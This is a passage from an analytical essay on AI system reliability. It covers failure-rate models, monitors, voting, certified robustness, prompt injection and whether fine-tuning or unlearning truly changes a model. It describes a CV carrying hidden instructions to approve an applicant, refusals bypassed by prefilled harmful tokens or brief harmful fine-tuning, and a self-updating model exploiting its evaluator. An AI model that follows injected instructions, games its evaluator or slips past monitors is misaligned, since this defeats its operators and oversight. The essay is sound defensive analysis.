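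Conventional software reliability models assume that testing and correction bring reliability ever closer to 1. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, doubt that this holds for AI, because an algorithm may contain intrinsic errors that nobody can remove. They point to a 1990 model by Bastani and Chen that adds two failure rates, one that falls with time and one that stays fixed. Someone who thinks training determines reliability could attribute the fixed rate to training, but the model doesn't show what causes it.

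### Counting failure modes in a neural network

Applying the handbook's method to AI is questionable in any case. According to EverySpec's catalogue entry for an earlier edition, *MIL-HDBK-189 Rev. A*, the handbook isn't intended to cover growth testing for software. Neural networks raise further doubts, including what to count as a failure mode.

A loose blade and a leaking seal in an engine are plainly different problems, but a chatbot's wrong answers about bereavement fares could be a separate failure mode or one instance of a general tendency to invent policies. Suppose that, of the 4 treated failures per 1,000 tasks, 1 involves wording that the developer used in fine-tuning and 3 involve other wordings. Fine-tuning removes the first completely and 60% of the others, so 1.2 remain. Counting all four as one mode gives an effectiveness of 0.7 and the correct forecast of 7.2 failures per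 1,000 tasks. If the developer counts only the failure with the fine-tuning wording as the mode, it will find an effectiveness of 1 and forecast 9, which is too pessimistic. If it measures effectiveness on that wording but applies the result to all four, it will forecast 6, which is too optimistic.

The handbook's models also assume that failure modes occur independently, so engineers can treat one without changing the rates of the others. But fine-tuning on fares might make answers about luggage worse, or better, and then $\lambda_{\text{left}}$ would no longer be 6. The developer could include these effects in $\lambda_{\text{new}}$ and let it be negative when their net effect is good, but nobody can know its value without testing the model on subjects that the fix wasn't meant to affect. By then the developer has measured the new failure rate and can use the formula only to explain it.

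Changes in use can also hide the effect of a fix. Hong and colleagues separate how often a troublesome event occurs from the probability that the system fails when it occurs. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 tasks involve bereavement fares and the chatbot gets 8% of them wrong, producing the 4 failures. A fix with an effectiveness of 0.7 cuts the 8% to 2.4%, leaving 1.2 failures. If such questions later double to 100 per 1,000 tasks, failures rise to 2.4, although the fix works as well as before. A developer who records only the failures might conclude that the fix had stopped working.

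The formula also gives every failure equal weight. If a fix prevents 2.8 misquoted fares and leaks one customer's passport number per 1,000 tasks, the failure rate falls from 10 to 8.2, but few airlines would consider that an improvement.

### Fresh evidence for each version

These problems affect forecasts much more than they affect simple comparisons. A developer can measure the overall failure rate before and after a change without a list of failure modes, which is close to what Pan and colleagues recommend. They require new evidence after each repair, such as retraining (a "fix" in the Department of Defense's terms). They would record each failure along with the amount of use, the software version, the documents and tools available to the system, and any corrective action, so that engineers can compare failure rates before and after a repair.

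Such a comparison takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10 failures per 1,000 tasks to 7.2, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 17,000 randomly sampled tasks on each version. If side effects left the rate at 8.2, it would need about 44,000. A popular chatbot may handle that many in a day, but a specialised one may take years. A company that rewrites its prompt every week may never collect enough evidence about any one version.

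Pooling failure data from different versions doesn't reliably solve the problem. Engineers often fit one smooth curve to the failures from a whole test period. In its handbook on software reliability, CSIAC (2013), a US defence information centre, advises against using that curve to assess the latest configuration if fixes during the period made the configurations so different that the curve fits badly.

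Pan and colleagues extend their approach to AI systems that update themselves. A system that turns its experience into lasting changes to its own weights is redesigning itself while people use it, so its design can't end at release. A lasting update may damage earlier abilities, and a higher score may mean only that the system has found a way to exploit the evaluator. Pan and colleagues would therefore give each update its own version record, have it tested independently, and compare failures before and after. A person would have to confirm any consequential change. They haven't tried this on a self-updating system, and the data problem would be severe for a system that changed every hour.

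### What is left of the engineering rule

If every change to a model is a redesign, the rule that maintenance can't raise inherent reliability may seem empty, because it would be true by definition and wouldn't help a developer choose which fixes to try.

The best reply is to classify an action by what it alters, before anyone knows whether it helped. A fine-tuning run that makes a model worse is then as much a redesign as one that makes it better. Restarting the software, reloading the same weights and replacing a faulty computer all count as maintenance. Parnas describes programs that slow down because they fail to release memory they no longer need. Clearing the memory restores their speed, but they will keep slowing down until somebody corrects the code. If the rule is right, no amount of maintenance will make a system better than a fresh copy on working hardware. Evidence could contradict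 this, so the rule isn't empty. But it is much less interesting than it was for aircraft, where airlines had spent heavily on overhauls that couldn't do what they hoped.

Calling a change a redesign also implies that the developer should test again, which is useful advice after fine-tuning. But no developer will run 17,000 tasks after correcting a comma in a prompt, and if Boiten is right, the developer can't pick out the few tests that matter. A reasonable compromise would be to run a small fixed set of tests after every change and a larger set after any change to the weights, though the small set would sometimes miss a prompt change that did real damage.

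The objection is right that we can't learn whether fine-tuning can remove 5% or 95% of a model's failures by calling it a redesign. Someone who believes that only the original training matters can accept the label and still argue that redesigns after release do little to improve reliability, because $d$ is small for most failure modes or because $\lambda_{\text{new}}$ cancels the gain. Experiments can test this quantitative claim.

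## The case that reliability belongs to the whole system

Even if fixes to a model achieve little, a developer may be able to build a more reliable product around it. Engineers have long made dependable machines out of parts that sometimes fail by adding spares, alarms and safety valves. People who favor this approach for AI accept that a model will keep making mistakes and focus on what happens after it makes one.

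The chapter *Safety* in Carnegie Mellon University's textbook on machine learning in production advises developers to treat every learned model as an unreliable component, because even a much improved model will eventually get something wrong. Developers can add safeguards outside the model, such as people who oversee its decisions, ways to undo its actions, guardrails, independent error detectors, backup components, and barriers that stop one component's mistake from spreading.

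The chapter borrows an example from safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which a tank holds flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high prevents the explosion even if the walls are thin.

Leveson's example is about safety, which the textbook distinguishes from reliability, so it doesn't settle whether reliability also depends on the whole system.

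Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model can lack the context needed to identify misuse. A phishing email may only mention a deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model isn't given, so it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary ones as well. They would put the main defences outside the model, for example in email scanners. Their essay is mostly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also make an exception for material that is harmful in any context. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others outside it, so blanket statements don't help.

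The argument about missing information does apply to reliability. If an airline changed its refund policy this morning, its chatbot could not have learned the new policy in training, but the surrounding software can supply it.

Vardhan (2026), in *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures*, claims that most failures in production start outside the model, in stale data, faulty routing between versions or overloaded computers. He gives no counts to support "most". He also proposes that reliability equals model quality multiplied by system integrity, but this formula understates his case. If both factors lie between 0 and 1, the surrounding system can never make the whole more reliable than the model alone, yet a monitor that catches the model's errors can do so.

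### The arithmetic of a monitor

A monitor that stops 90% of a model's failures cuts them from 2% of tasks to 0.2%, as in the earlier filter example, but only if it is equally good at catching every kind of failure. Suppose instead that half of the failures are of a kind it always misses. An airline's monitor might check answers against the same outdated fare page that misled the chatbot, for instance. Those failures affect 1% of tasks, and all of them get through. The monitor stops 90% of the rest, leaving another 0.1%, so the total is 1.1%. In general, the rate of failures that get through is

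$$q = p\,[\,b + (1-b)(1-c)\,],$$

where $p$ is the model's failure rate, $b$ is the share of failures in the monitor's blind spot, and $c$ is the share of the others that it catches. Here $p = 0.02$, $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0.9$. Raising $c$ to 0.99 would lower the total only from 1.1% to 1.01%, because nearly all the remaining failures are in the blind spot. A developer who tested the monitor only on failures it was built to recognise would measure 90% and wrongly expect 0.2%.

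Monitors also raise false alarms. In 10,000 tasks, the model fails 200 times and the monitor without a blind spot catches 180 of those failures. If it also flags 5% of the 9,800 correct answers, it raises 490 false alarms, almost three-quarters of its total. Withholding every flagged answer would cut wrong answers from 2% to 0.2%, but it would also cut the share of customers who get a correct answer from 98% to about 93%, making the chatbot less reliable by that measure.

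The airline could pass the 670 flagged cases to its staff. If staff get one in twenty wrong, they add about 34 errors to the 20 the monitor missed. The total of 54 errors in 10,000 tasks is still far fewer than 200, but staff now make most of them. Pan and colleagues accordingly include the burden of false alarms among their measures of a monitor, along with missed serious actions and the time taken to detect and contain a failure.

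Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen what users send to a model and what it sends back, involve the same trade-off. Almost everything people ask a popular chatbot is harmless, so a filter with a false-alarm rate of even 1% could block many more harmless conversations than harmful ones. Developers therefore need to know a filter's false-alarm rate as well as the share of attacks it stops.

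### Reporting and blocking

Whether a monitor counts as maintenance depends on what it does when it finds a problem. Suppose the gas tank has a pressure gauge as well as a valve. The gauge doesn't release gas, so it helps only if somebody reads it and acts.

A monitor that only reports might warn engineers about drift or record suspicious answers for them to read later, but every customer still gets the answer they would have got without it. This kind of monitor is part of maintenance, like the airlines' inspections for loose turbine blades.

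A monitor that blocks is like the valve. The same question now leads to a different result, so the system has a function it lacked at release. Adding the monitor redesigns the system, though not the model, and can raise the system's maximum reliability. Keeping the monitor running as specified afterward is maintenance again.

Some monitors are harder to classify. If an alarm goes to a clerk who can stop a refund before the money leaves, the monitor and the clerk together block the refund. If the alarm reaches the clerk a day later, it is only a report, even though the software could be identical.

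### Several models side by side

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, in the hope that they won't all make the same mistake. Machida (2025), a researcher at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, applies the idea to learned models. In his simplest design, two models classify the same image and the system answers only if they agree. He measures reliability as the probability that the system doesn't output an error,

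$$R = 1 - \alpha P_a,$$

where $P_a$ is the failure rate of the first model and $\alpha$ is the share of its failures on which the second model fails too. If each model fails on 2% of images and their failures are independent, $\alpha$ is 0.02 and only 0.04% of images produce an error. If the second model fails on half of the images that defeat the first, the figure is 1%.

A system that never answered would be perfectly reliable by this measure. If two independent models are each right on 98% of images, both are right on about 96%. The system gives no answer on nearly 4%, so it needs a fallback, such as a person or a slower method.

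Machida tried different pairings on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using two networks and two versions of each image, the original and one with added noise. Reliability ranged from 0.9916 to 0.9967. The best arrangement made fewer than half as many errors as the worst, although all of them drew on the same networks and image versions.

With three models the system can take a majority vote, which leaves fewer questions unanswered. If each model fails independently on 2% of tasks, at least two fail together on

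$$3(0.02)^2(0.98) + (0.02)^3 \approx 0.12\%$$

of them. But something has to count the votes, and that component can fail as well. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, add it to the calculation:

$$\theta_{\text{sys}} = \theta_V + (1 - \theta_V)\,\Phi.$$

Here $\theta_V$ is the voter's failure rate and $\Phi$ is the probability that at least two models fail. A voter that fails once in a thousand tasks would raise the system's failure rate from 0.12% to about 0.22%. Adding more models can't bring that rate below the voter's own.

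Tunctürk and colleagues also tested voting on a real task. Three models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, read web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the hazard statements for each substance. No model failed on substances with a single hazard statement. On substances with several, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini in 7 of 69 and Qwen in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed in one of 70. Voting protected the system against its weakest model, but using GPT-5-mini alone would have worked at least as well.

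The test covered only nine substances, each submitted ten times to each model, and repeated runs on one substance are hardly independent. When the researchers counted substances instead of runs, they couldn't tell whether the vote or the best model was more reliable. The models may also have seen the answers during training. Still, the result is a useful correction to the assumption that adding models must increase reliability. A developer may not know which model will be best for next month's tasks, and voting makes a bad choice matter less.

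Maintenance still matters in such systems. In a driving simulator, Machida's group damaged vehicle-detection models by randomly changing some of their weights. A system with three models could tolerate one damaged model but was unsafe with more. When the researchers periodically replaced the models with healthy copies, the car had no collisions on any of the tested routes, and more frequent replacement made driving safer. The replacements only restored the original weights, while the three-model architecture allowed the system to keep working until the replacement came.

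### Why copies of a model fail together

Companies often use one model to check another's work, and the checker is often the same model with a different prompt. Suppose a chatbot's weights encode the mistaken belief that passengers can claim a bereavement discount after they travel. A second copy told to act as a strict reviewer has the same belief, so it will probably approve an answer that repeats it. Different instructions may make the reviewer more careful, but they don't give it knowledge the first copy lacked.

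In the preprint *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another, and scored the results with fixed rules rather than a model as judge. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link between their failures. Choosing that model from a different company made no significant further difference, though the researchers had predicted it would.

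A rough calculation shows what such a link would do to a backup. Suppose two copies each fail on 2% of tasks, and nine-tenths of the tasks on which either fails defeat both. If $x$ is the share of tasks on which both fail, then the share on which at least one fails is $0.04 - x$, so

$$x = 0.9\,(0.04 - x), \qquad x \approx 1.9\%.$$

If the two copies failed independently, adding the second would remove nearly all the failures and leave a failure rate of 0.04%. It actually removes about one in twenty. The 90% figure may not hold for other tasks, and Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that such measures depend on how often each agent fails, but assuming independence clearly overstates how much the second copy helps.

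Shared failures do less harm in a chain, where every stage has to succeed, than in a system with a backup. If two stages each fail on 2% of tasks, the chain fails on almost 4% of tasks when the failures are independent, but on only 2% when they overlap completely. Multiplying probabilities as if failures were independent can make a chain look less reliable than it is and a backup look much more reliable.

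Choosing different models helps, but perhaps less than a buyer would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer, the same architecture or similar sizes, and between more accurate models. If a company upgrades both its chatbot and its monitor, each may make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may coincide.

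The components can also fail together because of something outside their weights. Three models that read the same corrupted document may all repeat its error, and Pan and colleagues note that a stage that adds no new information only reprocesses what the others already had. A useful checker might look up a fare in the booking system or run a program's tests instead of rereading the answer.

An engineer who can't assume that components fail independently could plan for the worst case, but the resulting guarantee may be too weak to be useful. If four components must all work and each is 75% reliable, the guaranteed reliability of the whole is zero, because each might fail on a different quarter of the tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the range of possible reliability by measuring how often components fail together. In data from one four-stage system, adding more of these measurements raised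 the guaranteed minimum from about 0.25 to 0.41. That is still low, but an operator can defend it without guessing.

### A guarantee from a wrapper

Most claims about monitors and voting are estimates from tests. Randomized smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee, though a narrow one, and in principle works with any existing classifier.

It deals with a well-known weakness of image classifiers. An attacker can often change an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier gives it a different label. Smoothing makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to the image smaller than

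$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result. In this formula $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ is the probability of the most common label on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ is the probability of the runner-up. $\Phi^{-1}$ (unrelated to the earlier $\Phi$) converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

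If $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, then

$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64.$$

On the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, an attacker with this allowance could change one value by about 163, or a hundred values by about 16 each.

The guarantee holds because changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. If the distance is small, the old and new clouds overlap so much that each label's share can't differ much between them. In the example, a change of size 0.5 could at worst reduce the top label's share from 90% to about 61%, and only a change of at least 0.64 could reduce it to half. The developer has to estimate the shares by sampling, so the stated radius has a small chance of being too large.

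In 2019 Cohen and colleagues used smoothing on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images, and they could guarantee a correct label on 49% of images against changes smaller than 0.5. Adding more noise extended the guarantee to changes up to 3.0 but hid more of each picture, so the guarantee covered only 12% of images and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%.

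These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that a wrapper can add reliability to a finished model. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) point out in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that useful guarantees usually require a classifier trained on noisy images. The theorem still holds for an ordinary classifier, but its predictions become less consistent under noise, so $p_A$ drops and the guaranteed radius shrinks or vanishes. Certifying a single image also typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the model.

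Researchers have tried to remove the need for special training by cleaning the noisy images first. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes a system that adds noise, removes most of it with a ready-made image-generating model, and passes the result to an unmodified classifier. This is closer to a true wrapper, but *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that errors in the cleaning step reduce performance when the guarantee has to cover larger changes, and it proposes further training to fix this.

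Lin and colleagues replace most of the repeated runs with a calculation that treats the network as roughly linear near each image. They report stronger guarantees than standard smoothing without noise training. They also report that the method uses nearly a tenth of the computation on ordinary hardware and runs up to 494 times faster on small devices. The method depends on an approximation that the 2019 theorem doesn't need.

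The main alternative builds the guarantee into the network. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) design every layer so that a small change in its input can't produce a larger change in its output. If the winning label leads by enough, no small change to the image can change the label. This guarantee is certain rather than probable and doesn't require thousands of runs. But a developer can't add it to an existing model, because it depends on both the architecture and the training. Hu and colleagues have trained such networks with one to two billion weights. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered examples, also requires access to the weights and gives no guarantee.

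All these guarantees ensure that the label will stay the same, which helps only if it was right to begin with. They also cover only the kind of change the mathematics describes. A rotated or fogged-over stop sign can differ from the original by much more than 0.64, although a driver would recognise it immediately. *Safety* therefore suggests using such checks as one part of a system, for instance to decide when to switch to a backup.

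### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection is a security problem in which someone hides instructions in material that a language model will read. A job applicant might put invisible text in a CV telling the model to approve the application. When a recruiter asks the model to assess the CV, the model may follow the applicant's instruction instead.

Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into ordinary web forms. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this remedy isn't available for language models. A model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text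 and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train the model to give it less weight, but nothing inside the model enforces the boundary between instructions and data. He thinks it's quite possible that prompt injection can never be fully prevented.

Average failure rates can mislead here, because an attacker chooses the input and can try again. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, and a persistent attacker makes 100 attempts with independent chances of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is

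$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

David C warns particularly against filters that look for known phrases, since attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. He recommends logging failed attempts to use tools, which may reveal an attacker who is still experimenting.

His main advice is to assume that someone will eventually mislead the model, and to limit what it can do when that happens. Conventional code, which doesn't depend on a language model's judgement, should enforce the limits. He describes a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, from Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on handling prompt injection through design. Their system, CaMeL, uses the structure of the software around the model to limit what an injected instruction can do.

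David C also passes on the rule that when a model reads something from an outside party, its permissions should drop to those of that party. An airline's assistant that opens a passenger's email could then look up that passenger's booking, but it couldn't read anyone else's or approve a refund. If the software never gives the model access to the refund tool while it handles the email, repeated attempts to trigger a refund are no more likely to succeed than a single attempt.

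The restriction makes the assistant less useful, since many passengers write because they are owed a refund, and it can no longer give them one without help from staff. Permissions also don't protect everything the model produces. An injected instruction could still make the model write a misleading summary of the email, and a member of staff might act on it. David C concludes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

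### If the model is no better

Critics can say that all the improvement is in the software around the model, and that the model itself is no more reliable. It still fails on 2% of tasks, can't tell instructions from data, and retains whatever false information it learned in training.

That is true, but customers use the whole system and care how often it fails. As with the standby pump, the system's inherent reliability can rise even if the original component does not improve.

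The objection is stronger when the model is used outside that system. An airline's monitor does not protect a hospital that licenses the same model, while an improvement to the weights could benefit both. Narayanan and Kapoor count the ability to monitor use as a possible safety advantage of closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's computers. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run them without the filters. These safeguards also work only while the operator keeps them on, and the operator may be tempted to relax them when customers complain about false alarms.

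Even for a single system, the choice of model matters, though overall failure rate may be the wrong basis for comparing models. Suppose an airline can license one model that fails on 2% of tasks, always in ways its monitor can recognise, or another that fails on 1.5%, half of the time in ways the monitor always misses. The monitor catches 90% of the failures it can recognise. With the first model, 0.2% of tasks end in an uncaught failure. With the second, about 0.8% do, so the system fails about four times as often even though the model itself fails less.

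## Does fine-tuning change what a model has learned or cover it?

An airline with good monitors around its chatbot may still want a model that makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the model learned a false rule in pretraining, that passengers can claim a bereavement discount after they travel. The developer fine-tunes it on a few thousand correct answers, and it now gives the right rule. Fine-tuning has either removed the false rule from the weights or left it there and only kept it out of the answers.

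The rival views of reliability first disagree about a matter of fact over what fine-tuning does. People who think only design and training count expect the false rule to remain after fine-tuning, thinly covered. Those who call every change a redesign can accept that the rule is only covered, as long as it stays covered.

### One thousand examples

The idea that fine-tuning only thinly covers what a model has learned owes much to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that later training mostly teaches a model how to present what it already knows, so a small set of examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMa, a Meta model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 examples without reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, people judged its answers at least as good as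 GPT-4's 43% of the time and Google Bard's 58% of the time. It also did better than the same LLaMa fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from another collection.

Those were leading chatbots in April 2023, and the comparison measured which answers people preferred, not how often a model fails. The safety results were less impressive. After training on a set that included 13 examples of partly or wholly refusing a request, the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts.

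A later paper, *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), found that about 100 examples were enough for most of the improvement fine-tuning could make to the style and format of answers to maths and multi-step questions. Well-formatted answers could still be wrong, but the models' reasoning kept improving with more examples. The paper concluded that models don't learn all their abilities in pretraining.

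Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blamed much of the dispute on undefined words such as "knowledge". They proposed to measure how much information somebody has to add to a model before it can do a task:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \text{length of the shortest program that scores at least } \delta \text{ on task } T, \text{ given the weights } \theta.$$

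The program can contain a prompt, a set of training examples or some extra weights, and its length in bits is a common measure for all three. The hypothesis is then that many difficult tasks need only a short program once the pretrained weights are available.

On a set of school maths problems, three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes, hundreds of times as long, raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that. This supports the hypothesis if the aim is a competent model, because the first large gain took so little information, but a reliable model also needs the later gains, which take far more.

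Post-training also did more than make old abilities easier to reach. The researchers' best maths score was 58.4% with the pretrained version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, and 82.8% with the post-trained version, which failed about 59% less often. Both models' post-training had included practice material for this test, so part of the gain may not carry over to other tasks. The measured program lengths are also only upper limits, since shorter programs may exist.

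One objection is that reasoning is too deep for superficial training to affect. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) finds that the superficial part of alignment is mainly style, such as numbered steps and openings like "To find". As Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe it, the paper counted a change as superficial if retraining only the model's output layer was enough to produce it, and for maths it wasn't. They reply that the output layer is a poor place to look for short programs. Even the stylistic changes affected accuracy, because a model that set out its steps got more answers right.

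Neither *LIMA* nor the 2026 study shows what large-scale reinforcement learning adds by itself. The first used none, and the second compared models before and after the whole of post-training. A good experiment would give the pretrained model many attempts at each problem. Suppose it solves a certain problem in 2 attempts out of 100, and the version trained by reinforcement solves it in 95. Over 200 independent attempts, the pretrained model would succeed at least once with probability

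$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 98\%.$$

The two models are nearly equal in what they *can* do, but a customer gets only one answer, and the chance of failure has fallen from 98% to 5%. If the pretrained model never solved the problem in any practical number of attempts, there would be a much stronger case that reinforcement learning had added a new ability. Reliability could improve greatly whether or not the ability was new.

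### Small changes over old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked inside fine-tuned networks for abilities learned before fine-tuning. They used networks simple enough that they knew what each one could do. In one experiment they trained a small network to count letters in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, strings always had exactly one more b than a, so the network could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

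When pretraining had given the network little practice with b, it tended to take this shortcut. It seemed to lose its ability to count a's, but removing 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a "wrapper" because it changes how the network uses an ability but leaves the ability intact. This counts against Boiten's claim that networks have no separable parts. However, the networks were tiny, and a wrapper is much easier to find when researchers already know which ability it hides.

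They also measured relearning cost, which is the amount of further training needed to bring a lost behaviour back. If a network recovers a skill after very little practice, the skill was probably still there. The measure needs a comparison, because a capable network might learn the same skill quickly from nothing. One way to express the result is as a saving,

$$s = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{fixed}}}{N_{\text{control}}},$$

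where $N_{\text{fixed}}$ is the number of training steps the fine-tuned network needs and $N_{\text{control}}$ is the number needed by a similar network that never had the skill. A saving near 1 suggests that the skill was only hidden, and a saving near 0 that it had gone. In the counting experiment the control took about 4,500 steps. Networks whose pretraining had prepared them well for the new task recovered the old one within 1,000 steps, a saving of at least 0.78. Those it had prepared poorly took about 3,000, a saving of 0.33. So the second group may really have lost something.

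A test on slightly more realistic models gave similar results. Jain and colleagues trained small language models to write children's stories, some with plot twists, and then used several kinds of fine-tuning to stop the twists. The most successful kind left an apparent twist in 12% of stories, the same share as in a control model that had never been trained on twists. When the researchers then trained both models to write twists, the fine-tuned model produced them in 56% of stories after 30 steps, compared with 31% for the control. After 3,000 steps the control had caught up. The less successful kinds of fine-tuning left twists in 31% to 69% of stories even before any retraining.

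These results depend on the step size the researchers used in fine-tuning (the $\eta$ of the training rule). Developers commonly fine-tune with a step size ten to a thousand times smaller than in pretraining. In the counting experiments, larger steps sometimes also changed the underlying computation. If that holds for large models, old learning survives fine-tuning partly because developers choose small steps in order to keep most of what the model has learned.

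### Refusals a few words deep

A safety refusal is a convenient thing to study because developers add it deliberately after pretraining. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared two models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the pretrained versions they came from. They took 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, and went through the answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position they measured how far the safety-trained model's predictions differed from the pretrained model's:

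$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{aligned}}(v)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}.$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next at position $k$. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins to comply. If the aligned model gives refusal a probability of 0.95 and the pretrained model gives it 0.30, then $D_k$ is about 0.96. If the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.45, $D_k$ is about 0.005.

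Qi and colleagues found that safety training had greatly changed the first few tokens of the models' answers and had changed later tokens much less. When they made the pretrained Llama-2 start its answer with an apology and a refusal, its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. Gemma's dropped from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught both models how a refusal usually continues.

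With this shallow training, the aligned Llama-2 gave harmful answers to none of the 330 requests in ordinary testing, and Gemma to about 2%. But when Llama-2's response already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued it in 42% of cases, rising to 57% after forty tokens. Retraining on harmful answers raised the rate of such answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in only six steps.

Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to what is missing from the training examples. People who write example answers for training don't start a harmful reply and then refuse halfway through. During reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses at the outset almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it isn't penalized for how it would have continued.

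They then fine-tuned the finished Llama-2 again on 256 examples of answers that start out harmful and turn into refusals, plus harmless material to preserve its other behaviour. The 42% fell to 2.8% and the 57% to 4.5%. On a general helpfulness test, its win rate against a reference model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Deliberately harmful fine-tuning could still break the new version, though often with less success.

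The researchers who showed that the first fix was shallow also made a deeper one by fine-tuning the same model. Its depth depended on which situations the training examples covered. The training method matters too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard way of training on pairs of better and worse answers with a staged version. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens.

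A fix may also be able to use what the model has already learned. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a signal inside aligned models that separates harmful from harmless answers more clearly the longer the answer goes on. Researchers could read it best at the special markers that normally open the assistant's turn. A model's internal activity can therefore contain good evidence that an answer it has started is harmful.

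### Facts that unlearning hides

Sometimes a developer wants a model to lose information altogether, such as how to make weapons. Filtering the pretraining data and training again from scratch may be the surest method, but it is very expensive, so researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that alter a finished model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether these methods actually remove the information.

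They count a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning don't depend on what the fact was. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If an unlearning method removes that fact, it should produce the same weights, apart from random variation, as it would have if the true date had been 1949. Any systematic difference means the weights still contain information about the date.

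Nobody can check this directly, so they used a version of relearning that avoids teaching the model the answers again. They divided a collection of unrelated facts into five groups of 157 and applied unlearning to all five. Then they retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Learning the dates of some events shouldn't reveal the dates of others. If accuracy on the fifth group recovers anyway, the information must have been in the weights all along. Their score was

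$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}},$$

with both accuracies measured on the fifth group.

The experiments, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, tested three unlearning methods on historical dates, general exam questions and questions about hazardous subjects. The results include only cases in which the model kept at least 95% of its accuracy on other material. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. One method trained the model on wrong answers. The airline's training on its fares is similar, except that the new answers are right. The airline's false rule has probably survived too.

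Facts learned in fine-tuning seemed easier to remove. Deeb and Roger made up people and birthdays, taught the birthdays to the model and then tried to remove them with three methods. With two of the methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays could reach 31.2% on the same multiple-choice test after retraining, so very little may have been left. If this result generalizes, a developer can remove a mistake introduced in fine-tuning but can often only hide one from pretraining. However, the result comes from a single artificial dataset, and the third method failed even there.

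A low recovery rate can't prove that the information is gone, because a better method might still recover it, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. A high recovery rate is much better evidence that the information was only hidden.

Most unlearning research has used an easier test, which is to check a model's answers to a set of questions. According to *K-Bench* (2026), researchers who change the weights tend to assume that these answers are enough to show what the model still knows. Other methods intervene while the model runs, without changing its weights. They protect its general abilities but may not remove the unwanted information.

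### Narrow training with broad effects

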